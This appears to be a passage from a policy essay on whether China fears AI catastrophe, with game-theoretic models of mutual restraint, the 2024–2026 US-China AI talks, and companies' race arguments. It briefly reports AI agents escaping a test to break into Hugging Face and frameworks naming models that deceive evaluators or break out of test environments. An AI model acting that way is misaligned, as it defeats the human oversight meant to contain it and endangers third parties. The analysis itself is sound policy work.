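| Wen Gao's paper on catastrophic AGI | 2021 | 2023–2024, after ChatGPT |
| Laboratories trying to build AGI | By 2022 | Mostly 2026 |
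| The Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight | July 2024 | August 2024 |
| DeepSeek's R1 | January 2025 | Almost immediately |
| *Qiushi* on an intelligence explosion | November 2026 | Almost immediately |

The quick reactions to the plenum and R1 came when Americans were already arguing about the subject, whereas Gao's paper had no such audience in 2021. By the time of the plenum, analysts were looking for signs of Chinese concern about extreme risks, and when R1 was released, Washington was already worried about losing its lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how ideas from the AI industry had by then become popular among American policymakers, including that AGI was imminent and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage.

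Part of the delay was healthy caution, since a scientist's paper is much weaker evidence of a government's views than a Central Committee document. Caution explains the delay on AGI less well, because the companies had stated their goals openly. Many American writers in 2025 were answering politicians who opposed restraint on the grounds that China was racing to AGI, which made it tempting to reply that there was no race.

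The Economist asked in 2024 whether Xi was a "doomer", a term from America, and The New York Times asked in 2026 where China's doomers were. Between the two headlines, China's internet regulator published its most explicit warning yet about loss of control of AI. Someone who read only the headlines would have thought Chinese concern was fading, but the official language was getting stronger.

On this record, the best specialists mostly based their answers on Chinese evidence, but the questions they answered depended largely on the mood in Washington and the AI industry. In 2017 Americans asked whether China would overtake them, in 2023 whether it would cause a disaster, in 2025 whether it was racing to AGI, and in 2026 whether it would slow down. Readers could easily mistake a confident answer to any of these questions for an answer to whether China's leaders feared a catastrophe.

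## Whether shared fear makes China a workable partner

China's leaders could fear an AI catastrophe and still refuse to slow down, and they could help keep dangerous models away from terrorists without fearing one much. Anyone who hopes that shared fear will make China a partner therefore has to explain how fear would lead to cooperation. The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI several times since 2024, so there is now a short record to test that explanation against.

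### Why rivals might cooperate

An AI that nobody controls would endanger both the country that built it and that country's rivals. No government would gain from that, so even two governments that agree on nothing else would both prefer to prevent it.

Each country also benefits when the other is careful. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company's test, it could shut down American hospitals, so the US government has a selfish reason to want Chinese laboratories to build good sandboxes. A reliable Chinese method of shutting down a model that ignores instructions could also make Americans safer. Rivals rarely benefit from each other's technical progress in this way. A quieter Chinese submarine, for example, makes America less safe.

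Washington and Beijing wouldn't have to trust each other much to cooperate. In 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link. In 1971 they promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They remained enemies and kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready for use against each other.

Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark defend a broad version of this argument, in which the fear of losing control restrains every government. CBS News reports that Jensen Huang, then head of the American chip company Nvidia, said in April 2026 that American and Chinese researchers had to talk to each other and that such contact was "glaringly missing". Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, so Huang also had a commercial reason to prefer friendlier relations. Dario Amodei supports the argument at most in part, because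 he wants global cooperation but also wants democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as they can.

Most China specialists who favour cooperation have something narrower in mind. Kwan Yee Ng's list covers cybersecurity practices, terrorist misuse and technical talks, and leaves out a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, similarly suggested that the two governments might discuss uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

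The two countries' interests overlap most on biological misuse. A terrorist's engineered virus would threaten both, and neither would weaken itself by helping to stop it. But cooperation could still require a sacrifice from Chinese companies, which might have to stop publishing the weights of models that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

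Cooperating against cyberattacks is harder because China and the United States hack each other. They could agree to keep powerful tools away from criminals, but both would probably go on using them. Each also blames the other's models. According to Frudd, Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models. China's minister of state security had warned about American ones.

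Runaway agents create a different problem, since an escape can look like an attack. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing would have seen a skilled intrusion from American computers and might have retaliated before anyone explained that a test had gone wrong. A quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation without requiring either country to give up any part of its AI programme.

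### What restraint would have to be worth

The broad version, in which both countries slow down, requires much more. A simple model shows what an American president would have to believe to try it. Its numbers are invented for illustration and measure how good each outcome is for the United States.

| Outcome | Value to the United States |
|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 10 |
| The United States holds back while China races | −10 |
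| The United States races | 2 |

Let p be the chance that China will hold back if the United States does. The average value of restraint is then 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. Racing has a value of 2, so restraint is the better choice only if p is greater than 60%. A president who thought China had a 50% chance of reciprocating would race, even though he thought mutual restraint was by far the best outcome.

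Suppose verification would expose Chinese cheating early enough for the United States to catch up, so that holding back alone loses it only 2 points instead of 10. Holding back then has an expected value of 10p − 2(1 − p), which beats racing if p exceeds 33%. Verification helps here by reducing the damage from a mistake about China, even if it doesn't make China more honest.

The final case again has no verification, but racing is itself dangerous because a hurried American company might lose control of its own model. If this danger lowers the value of racing to −6, restraint is the better choice when 20p − 10 is greater than −6, so p only has to exceed 20%.

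This last figure is too favourable to restraint. If an American race is dangerous, a Chinese race could also end in an AI escaping and harming Americans, so holding back while China races should be worth less than −10. Subtracting the same 8 points gives −18 and raises the threshold to 43%. That is probably too high, because one country racing from behind is likely to be less dangerous than two racing each other.

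| Assumption | Holding back alone | Racing | Restraint pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing is fairly safe, no verification | −10 | 2 | 60% |
| Racing is fairly safe, good verification | −2 | 2 | 33% |
| An American race is dangerous, no verification | −10 | −6 | 20% |
| Any race is equally dangerous, no verification | −18 | −6 | 43% |

The president's opinion of China is the same in the first and third rows, and only the change in his opinion of AI lowers the chance he needs from 60% to 20%. Two Americans who both put p at 40% would disagree about policy if one thought racing was fairly safe and the other thought it could end in disaster. Some of Washington's disagreement about whether China is sincere may therefore come from disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

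The chance that China would reciprocate also differs from the chance that it is serious. The earlier analyst who put the chance that China is serious at 30% might think a serious China would have only a 50% chance of reciprocating, because it could still distrust Washington, and an unserious one a 5% chance. Her p, the overall chance of reciprocation, would then be 18.5%, which is too low to justify restraint in any row of the table. On the same assumptions, the second analyst, who began at 70%, would get 36.5%, which is enough in the second and third rows.

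CBS News reports that Alex Capri, a lecturer at the National University of Singapore, calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. That would be worse than this model suggests, because in a strict prisoner's dilemma a country does best by racing while the other holds back. If that outcome were worth 12 to the United States, racing would beat restraint whatever China did, so no value of p would justify holding back in a single round.

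But a president who thought that winning the race might mean building something nobody could control would value victory at less than 12. If he valued it well below 10, mutual restraint would again be his best outcome, and he would hold back if he were confident enough that China would too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. So if both governments strongly fear AI, trust can solve a dilemma that it otherwise couldn't. Xi would have to make the same calculation with his own numbers, including the chance that Washington would keep its word.

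### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to them. White House and State Department officials met a delegation led by the Chinese Foreign Ministry. The governments issued no joint statement, but each published a summary that described an exchange about AI's risks. The Americans said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

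Two years passed without a second round of talks. Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons, but little other cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. AI improved greatly during those two years, so the gap counts against the idea that a growing danger will by itself bring the governments together. The gap reveals no more about Beijing than about Washington, which changed presidents midway and had new priorities.

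The talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry said that he and Xi had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent described a "protocol" meant above all to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The White House had not confirmed any new dialogue, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from the public to stop hackers from exploiting it, which may have helped by giving both governments a concrete danger to discuss.

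Bessent also said he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead. He planned to put American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Daniel Remler, by contrast, thinks Beijing is less likely to negotiate while it believes it is behind. If both are right, each government prefers to negotiate when it is ahead, which they cannot both be at once. By June Bessent was calling a Chinese lead America's biggest AI risk, according to Seth (2026), *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

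On 20 September Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported the next day that the talks had excluded chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI and placed it under the mechanism for trade consultations. The ministry was apparently not counting the earlier talks in Geneva.

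China accepted within a week. The White House fact sheet on Xi's visit to Washington, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange by November, and a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same three points in almost the same words. Such a close match is unusual for these two governments and is good evidence that they had agreed on a text.

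The two governments differed over what to call AI. The White House said both countries had agreed to say "super intelligence", its term for AI in general. A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording, according to Al Bayan's *Washington and Beijing Cooperate to Address AI-Related Incidents*. Xinhua kept writing "AI".

Trump's comments are harder to reconcile with the fact sheet. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, he wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Afterwards, according to Al Bayan, he told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead, and that the leaders had not spent much time on the subject. A Chinese official judging whether Washington was serious would have had trouble knowing which remark to believe. *The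 U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also contrasts the private talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next round to cover testing methods and how to keep human judgment in charge of AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the alert channel was still not working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites sources who told Reuters that the governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

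Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced the next day that they would create "joint guardrails". This was a change, because he had argued that regulation would help China. He joked that super intelligence "may be too super" but did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would be negotiated, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd reports.

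The Chinese account was less specific. Xinhua repeated Xi's general call for human control, as Rediff notes, but did not report a promise of joint rules. It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place as a separate meeting. KJZZ describes the leaders' talks and reports that the trip produced mostly agreements to continue discussions.

| Talks | American account | Chinese account | What both accounts contain |
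|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange on risks, and concern about Chinese misuse | Exchange on risks, and a protest against American restrictions | An exchange of views |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A "protocol" on non-state actors, from Bessent | An intergovernmental dialogue | Talks would begin |
| Washington, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" dialogue and incident channel | AI dialogue and incident channel | A dialogue and an incident channel |
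| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" and a military understanding | Work together on risks and keep AI under human control | Human control, as a general principle |

In substance, the two governments have agreed to keep talking, to set up an incident channel and to keep AI under human control. They have not publicly agreed on a limit on what companies may build, a common test for dangerous abilities, or even a definition of an incident.

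China's quick acceptance of the alert system is still useful evidence of its willingness to cooperate. Beijing had rejected Amodei's slowdown, which would have preserved an American lead, but it accepted an American proposal that put the same duty on both countries. That duty was very light, though, so accepting it shows only that China will cooperate when it has to do very little. A better test would be whether Beijing uses the channel to report an escape by a Chinese model before foreigners discover it.

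### Fear without trust

Two frightened governments may still race if each expects the other to cheat. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme shows that governments can cheat even when a danger threatens everyone. China has also refused to talk when relations were bad. Its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. China could easily respond the same way to an AI incident that embarrassed it.

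Those who see China as a workable partner can answer that the narrow measures require little trust. If Washington warned Beijing about an escaped AI agent, it would reduce the risk that China mistook an accident for an attack, even if Beijing never sent warnings in return. But a state that had deliberately hacked its rival could use the same channel to claim that an agent had escaped, and the rival would have to decide whether to believe it. Each government would therefore need to send technical evidence with its warnings, such as records of the agent's instructions and actions, which intelligence agencies on both sides would be reluctant to share.

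### Different fears

Chinese officials worry about threats to Party rule, a concern Americans don't share, and might want help with them. Without an agreed definition of a safety incident, Beijing could report an American chatbot's advice to Chinese dissidents as one, while Washington would call it free speech.

The two countries' fears don't have to match perfectly, though. The Party may worry that hackers will cause unrest and the US Treasury that they will empty bank accounts, but both want to stop the hackers. Their fears about loss of control also overlap more than they used to. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, writes in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that China's latest safety framework names models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves.

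Zhao finds a larger difference in what each side would do about these dangers. Amodei proposes an independent evaluator inside each laboratory, with continuing access to a model during training. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules don't give outside evaluators continuing access to the laboratory. The framework recommends that developers check safety during training but doesn't require it. Amodei's plan isn't American law either, so neither government yet has a system of independent evaluators that the other could rely on.

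This matters much more for a slowdown than for an alert system. China could report an escape without changing how it regulates training, but the United States could hardly accept a Chinese promise about training unless independent observers could watch the training.

### Would China trade safety for chips?

Some Americans suspect, with some reason, that Beijing wants the talks mainly to get relief from chip controls. In Geneva, China complained about American restrictions, and Xi made a similar complaint in his July speech. The Commerce Ministry's decision to treat AI as part of the trade consultations also makes it easier to exchange concessions on AI for concessions on trade. He Lifeng, the vice premier who discussed the alert system with Bessent, is China's chief trade negotiator.

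The events of 2026 suggest that China did not make relief from export controls a condition of talking about AI. It accepted the channel after talks that left out export controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times. The weekend before, Washington had announced an agreement with nine partners to protect AI supply chains. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman criticised what VOA paraphrased as "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, but Xi still met Trump and discussed AI with him.

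This evidence is limited because Xi had many other reasons to attend. He was hosting a regional summit, and he and Trump had tariffs to discuss. China may also be waiting to ask for chips until the United States wants something more valuable than an alert system, such as limits on open-weight models. Such a request wouldn't prove that China's concern was fake. In a slowdown, a country that is behind would give up more of what it had hoped to achieve, so it could sincerely fear AI and still demand something in return. But if Washington gave China advanced chips in return, it would be helping China build the systems that both governments said they feared.

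### No one to enforce a deal

No court or police force could make either country keep a promise on AI. The usual answer is that governments keep many agreements because they expect to gain from them for years. If each round of the earlier game lasts a year, a country that cheats gets 12 points instead of 10 in the first year. But if the other country notices and resumes racing, both get only 2 points in every later year, so the country that cheated gains 2 points once and loses 8 each year after that.

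The answer fails if cheating goes unnoticed for a long time, or if one year of secret racing could win the contest permanently and leave the victim no chance to retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner rejects a safety treaty largely because he expects something like the second case, while Matt Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give either country such a decisive advantage. Whether an agreement with China looks workable therefore depends partly on how quickly someone thinks AI could shift the balance of power, and not only on their opinion of the Chinese government.

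An alert system is less vulnerable to this problem because neither country could win the race by withholding a warning. A government that stopped sending warnings could expect to stop receiving them. China would lose a good deal from that, because the most capable models are American and their failures may be the first sign of what Chinese models will do several months later.

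## How AI companies and US officials use China in arguments for racing

Many people in the American AI industry never ask how an agreement with China might work, because they assume China would not slow down whatever it had agreed. Thompson often hears this reasoning when he talks about AI safety, and he sets it out in four steps:

1. America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
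2. America can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. Therefore America can't slow down.

The conclusion follows from steps 2 and 3 alone, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Someone who accepts all four steps believes that America is heading for a disaster it can't stop, which is an odd conclusion for a policy argument. People who use the argument without despairing presumably doubt step 1, or think the danger would be manageable if America won.

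### What the argument takes for granted

Step 3, the premise about Chinese intentions, is a prediction about what China would do, not a claim about what its leaders fear. It is untested, because America has never slowed down and waited to see whether China would follow. Beijing's rejection of Dario Amodei's proposal is poor evidence for the premise, since his plan would have kept China behind.

Step 2 also assumes, among other things, that Chinese laboratories would keep up their present speed if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. According to the article, Chinese companies train on the answers of American models, copy methods that American laboratories have proven, and buy similar training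 data more cheaply. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would have roughly six months' less American work to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would reduce America's lead but probably not eliminate it.

These rough estimates are about moderate slowdowns. If America stopped completely for several years, China would presumably pass it even with no one to follow. But step 2 doesn't distinguish between a six-month delay and a complete halt.

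The argument also depends on a Chinese lead being decisive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has given the most dramatic version. Matt Sheehan, who doubts it, described it to Thompson as the claim that a China with superintelligence could destroy US cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep America permanently subservient. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

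The argument also needs the lead to last, because a lead of only a few months would matter much less. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei wrote that a temporary lead might become durable because AI systems would eventually help to build better AI systems. He now says that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to control AI. A leader that is more likely to pull away for good is therefore also less likely to stay in control of what it has built. Bauschard similarly asks why anyone assumes that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to overpower everything else.

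### OpenAI

Sam Altman made the case for racing in a *Washington Post* article in July 2024 (summarised in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*). He wrote that the world had to choose between an AI led by America and its allies and an authoritarian one, and that there was "no third option". As evidence of the other side's intentions, he cited Vladimir Putin's statement that whoever won the AI race would rule the world, and China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, both from 2017. Russia has never been close to the front in AI, and when China's plan came out, Rogier Creemers warned against reading it as a bid for world domination.

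Altman wanted stronger security, many more data centres and power stations, clearer rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. OpenAI itself needed the data centres and power. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* interpreted his proposals as generally implying that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Altman told reporters that governments were not acting urgently enough, according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024).

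The requests became more specific in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's (2025) submission described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Its main new evidence was DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI conceded that R1 was at best level with several American models, but thought it showed that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It also called DeepSeek "state-controlled", and supported this mostly by citing what Chinese law could force the company to do, such as handing over user data. Such laws are a reason for a hospital not to use DeepSeek, but they don't show that the Party was directing its research.

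OpenAI then argued that state AI laws would help China because they were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. State legislators had proposed 781 AI bills that year. OpenAI asked for federal protection from state rules on the safety of frontier models, in return for voluntary cooperation with the government. It made a similar argument about copyright, saying that Chinese companies would train on the world's books and articles whatever the law said, so American companies needed to be free to do so too. Newspapers and authors were already suing OpenAI over its training data, and Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, noted how well the argument suited the company.

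A burden that falls on only one competitor does help the other, but how much it affects the race depends on its size. OpenAI did not show that safety rules or payments to publishers would erase a lead of several months.

That October OpenAI (2025) wrote to the government again, arguing that America had to add generating capacity faster because China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and America only 51. By 2026 Altman sounded more worried about AI itself. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he named two major risks: people losing control of AI, and one person or company gaining too much power. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes him as trying to be on both sides of the industry's divide.

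### Anthropic

In the same month, Anthropic cited the same Chinese model, R1, to ask for different things. In its submission on the Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about making biological weapons, even when their malicious purpose was obvious, but was not yet capable enough to directly threaten national security. This test is one of the few pieces of evidence in these documents about how carefully a Chinese company treats catastrophic risk, although a competitor ran it.

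Anthropic concluded that the government should learn to test any powerful model, foreign or American, and should keep its AI Safety Institute. If the tests found serious dangers, Anthropic said, the law should require developers to run such tests. Anthropic also wanted to "widen the U.S. AI lead" by restricting the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the existing rules on sales to China. It asked for more money to stop smuggling and for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

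The two companies also disagreed about sales to third countries. President Biden had left a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced chips. OpenAI wanted more countries in the top tier and no limits on their computing power. Anthropic feared that some chips sold to middle-tier countries would end up in China, so it wanted to lower the amount those countries could buy without review, then about $40 million per order. Two months later, OpenAI announced a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates, a middle-tier country.

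The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #11*, accused OpenAI of "full jingoism" in its first paragraph. He preferred the detail in Anthropic's submission but disliked how much it de-emphasized the risk of human extinction. Anthropic was writing to an administration that cared about beating China and stressed the reasons most likely to persuade it. The submissions are therefore weak evidence even of what the companies feared.

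Amodei has been more consistent about China than about slowing down. In 2023 he told Congress that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). After DeepSeek released R1, he wrote that chip controls had become "even more existentially important", as quoted by ChinaTalk. In a later paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic wrote that America's main task was to avoid squandering its advantage, which the company attributed largely to computing power.

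By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that the models of 2023 had been too weak to teach researchers much about controlling AI, but that they could learn a lot from current ones, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He gave two reasons for changing his mind, neither of them about China. AI was now helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do.

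China reappeared in Amodei's argument. He in effect replaced step 2 with a weaker premise, that America can slow down, but by no more than its lead over China. A larger lead would then allow more time for safety work, so in an essay about restraint he also asked for stricter chip controls and action against distillation. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Amodei wanted to coordinate with China on safety and keep the chip controls.

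Anthropic also stands to gain from this programme. It doesn't sell chips, so the controls do it little harm, and they hold back Chinese companies that offer similar models for much less money. Distillation copies products like Anthropic's. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage", and a leading company can easily accept a slowdown that binds every competitor equally. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. He also objects to Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors, because bank supervisors can rely on the threat of serious government penalties.

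### Meta and Nvidia

Mark Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* two days before Altman's article in 2024. He too wanted America to stay ahead of China, but argued that keeping models closed would not help because China was good at espionage and would steal them. He thought secrecy would mainly hurt America and its allies. Meta then gave its models away and made its money from advertising, so it wanted the government to leave open models alone. In July 2026 he defended broad access to "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments, Axios reports. The day before, Amodei had called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips and distillation that helped China build powerful open-weight models.

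Zuckerberg was ready to use China as an argument as early as 2018, when he testified to the Senate about privacy. His notes included a reply to anyone who proposed breaking up Facebook, which Abiri quotes as a warning that this would "strengthen" Chinese companies.

Nvidia, which would profit from selling chips to China, makes almost the reverse of Anthropic's argument. In May 2025 Jensen Huang called the chip controls a failure because they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. That November he told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race, then issued a softer statement that America had to win by racing ahead and attracting developers everywhere. On this view, America stays ahead by selling chips to China, because Chinese programmers who use Nvidia's chips remain dependent on American technology.

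Huang is also the only one of these executives to argue publicly that treating China as an adversary is part of the problem. CBS News quotes him blaming this attitude for the lack of contact between researchers.

| Who | Claim about China | What they asked for | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2024 | It plans to lead in AI by 2030 | Data centres, power, a US-led coalition | Faster growth for OpenAI |
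| OpenAI, 2025 | It is determined to overtake America and is closing the gap | Relief from state laws, freedom to train on copyrighted work | Fewer rules and lower costs |
| Anthropic, 2025 | It is building powerful AI with military uses | Government testing and tighter chip controls | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Amodei, 2026 | Its projects will pull ahead if America slows too much | A coordinated slowdown, chip controls, action on distillation | Slower rivals and protection from copying |
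| Zuckerberg, 2024 | It would steal closed models anyway | Freedom to release open models | Wider use of Meta's models |
| Huang, 2025 | It will build its own chips if it can't buy them | Permission to sell chips to China | Chinese customers |

The claim that America must stay ahead of China therefore settles very little about policy. The companies disagree about how AI progress works, above all about whether it depends more on scarce chips, loose rules or many users. Those are factual questions that someone could answer without knowing what Xi Jinping fears about AI. The companies' evidence about China is nearly all about its ambition and capacity, and a country with both could still be frightened of what it is building.

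### The politicians

American politicians have mostly used the claim against regulation. Abiri reports that in May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have banned state regulation of AI for ten years, and that supporters warned America would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law. Senator Ted Cruz also said that May that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with "European-style regulations". OpenAI had asked for protection from state laws two months before the House vote, and Google had made a similar request, but the timing doesn't prove that either company was behind the vote.

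The statements of September 2026 were blunter. When Democrats wanted to delay a recess so that Congress could pass AI safeguards, Speaker Mike Johnson responded that losing the race to China would be "a threat to every single American", according to CBS News. Cruz's preference for American killer robots over Chinese ones is closer to Thompson's four steps, because Cruz accepted that the machines might be dangerous. President Trump gave only the premise that a lead is decisive, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" None of them offered evidence about what China would do if America slowed down.

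Their administration's conduct suggests that it doesn't fully believe the strongest version of the racing argument either. A government that thought everything depended on winning would be very reluctant to sell its rival the means to catch up. Trump kept the controls on the most advanced chips but was open to selling China Nvidia's H200. By September his administration had also avoided harsher measures against smuggling in south-east Asia and against Chinese companies that had copied American models, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

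A less damning possibility is that Trump believes in the race but thinks the US would lose too much by pressing China harder. China can cut off the rare earths that American missiles and drones need, and Kyle Chan pointed out to the same outlet that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. Trump did restrict China's access to chips further in November. Chinese leaders could likewise fear AI but think they would lose too much by holding back.

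### What the critics say

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that the rivalry is real and asks whether giving up safety rules would help America win it. He calls this approach the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it makes sense only if the rules slow companies down, the lead gained by dropping them lasts, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall.

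Abiri disputes that America can keep a lasting lead, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. Chinese systems have stayed about seven months behind since 2023. His conclusion still partly holds, since a dangerous ability that appears in America would reach China, and perhaps everyone with a computer, within a year. His second objection concerns whether rules slow companies down, but much of the research he draws on is about environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to AI. His third and strongest objection is that rules on testing and on ordering synthetic DNA protect Americans from terrorists and accidents whatever China does. Dropping them exposes Americans to those dangers at once in return for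 a lead that may not last.

Zilan Qian attacks the idea that China is about to win. She describes a "but China" bundle, in which people answer every proposal for regulation with some Chinese strength, such as talent, data or electricity. Qian thinks these strengths are real but mostly irrelevant to who has the best models in the next few years:

- Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones.
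- Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of the text on the web, so companies in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, material.
- China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks.

The last point counters much of OpenAI's letter about gigawatts. Qian also complains that Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, often by reading central policy documents as descriptions of what China can do. Altman comes close to doing this when he uses the 2030 target.

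She thinks the plan to get further ahead before slowing down could defeat its own purpose. One way to widen the lead is to advance American AI faster, including through recursive self-improvement. America would then be taking the same risk that the lead was supposed to give it time to reduce.

Abiri and Qian reach similar conclusions from nearly opposite facts. Abiri says the gap between American and Chinese AI has collapsed, so moving faster gains America little, while Qian says the gap has held, so America has room for some rules. Critics could fairly say that both, like the companies, would reach the same conclusion whatever the size of the gap. The two arguments are compatible if the gap is small but stable, which is roughly what estimates in months show.

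Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whose paper Abiri cites, goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that the story of a race to superintelligence is largely American. Later evidence about Chinese companies has weakened his case, but it still has some force against politicians who speak as if the Chinese state had an American-style project.

### An interested party can be right

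A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but the claim may still be true. OpenAI was right that China had an official target for 2030 and that the American lead was a matter of months, and leading Chinese laboratories want to build AGI. Several people with no AI products to sell, including Sheehan and Bauschard, also accept that America could be worse off if it stopped alone.

Some advocates also ask for measures that would hurt their own interests. Amodei's November proposals include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, which would bind Anthropic while it is among the leaders. By his own account, the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition for international tools to slow AI down if it began to escape human control. Many presumably own shares that would lose value in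 a slowdown.

The defence best supports a modest claim, that China is a serious competitor and would not accept permanent second place. Thompson's step 3 requires a stronger claim, that China would keep racing even if America slowed down and offered terms that bound both countries equally. Chinese companies' desire for AGI doesn't show this, since American companies want it too and two of their chief executives have called for a slower pace.

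### Whether the claim makes itself true

Critics of Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that if Americans keep saying whoever wins AI wins everything, Chinese leaders may come to believe it. There is some evidence for this. Wen Gao, who had warned in 2021 that self-improving AI could be catastrophic, wrote in *People's Daily* in February 2025 that AI was the "strategic commanding height" of competition between major powers, according to Abiri. Abiri also describes a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice. In 2023 Beijing dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, and some scholars think it did so to give Chinese companies an edge.

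American talk of a race did not create China's AI ambitions. China announced its 2030 target seven years before Altman's article, and Chinese laboratories were pursuing AGI by 2022. Beijing also relaxed many rules in 2023 because the economy was weak. But American talk may have made China's ambitions more urgent and given Chinese companies an argument against regulation.

American actions have probably mattered more than American words. Since Washington restricted chip sales, China has worked hard to make its own, and it has avoided buying the H200 even when Trump was willing to sell it. Huang can cite this as proof that the controls backfired. Supporters can answer that Beijing wanted independence from foreign technology long before the controls, and that Chinese companies are still short of chips.

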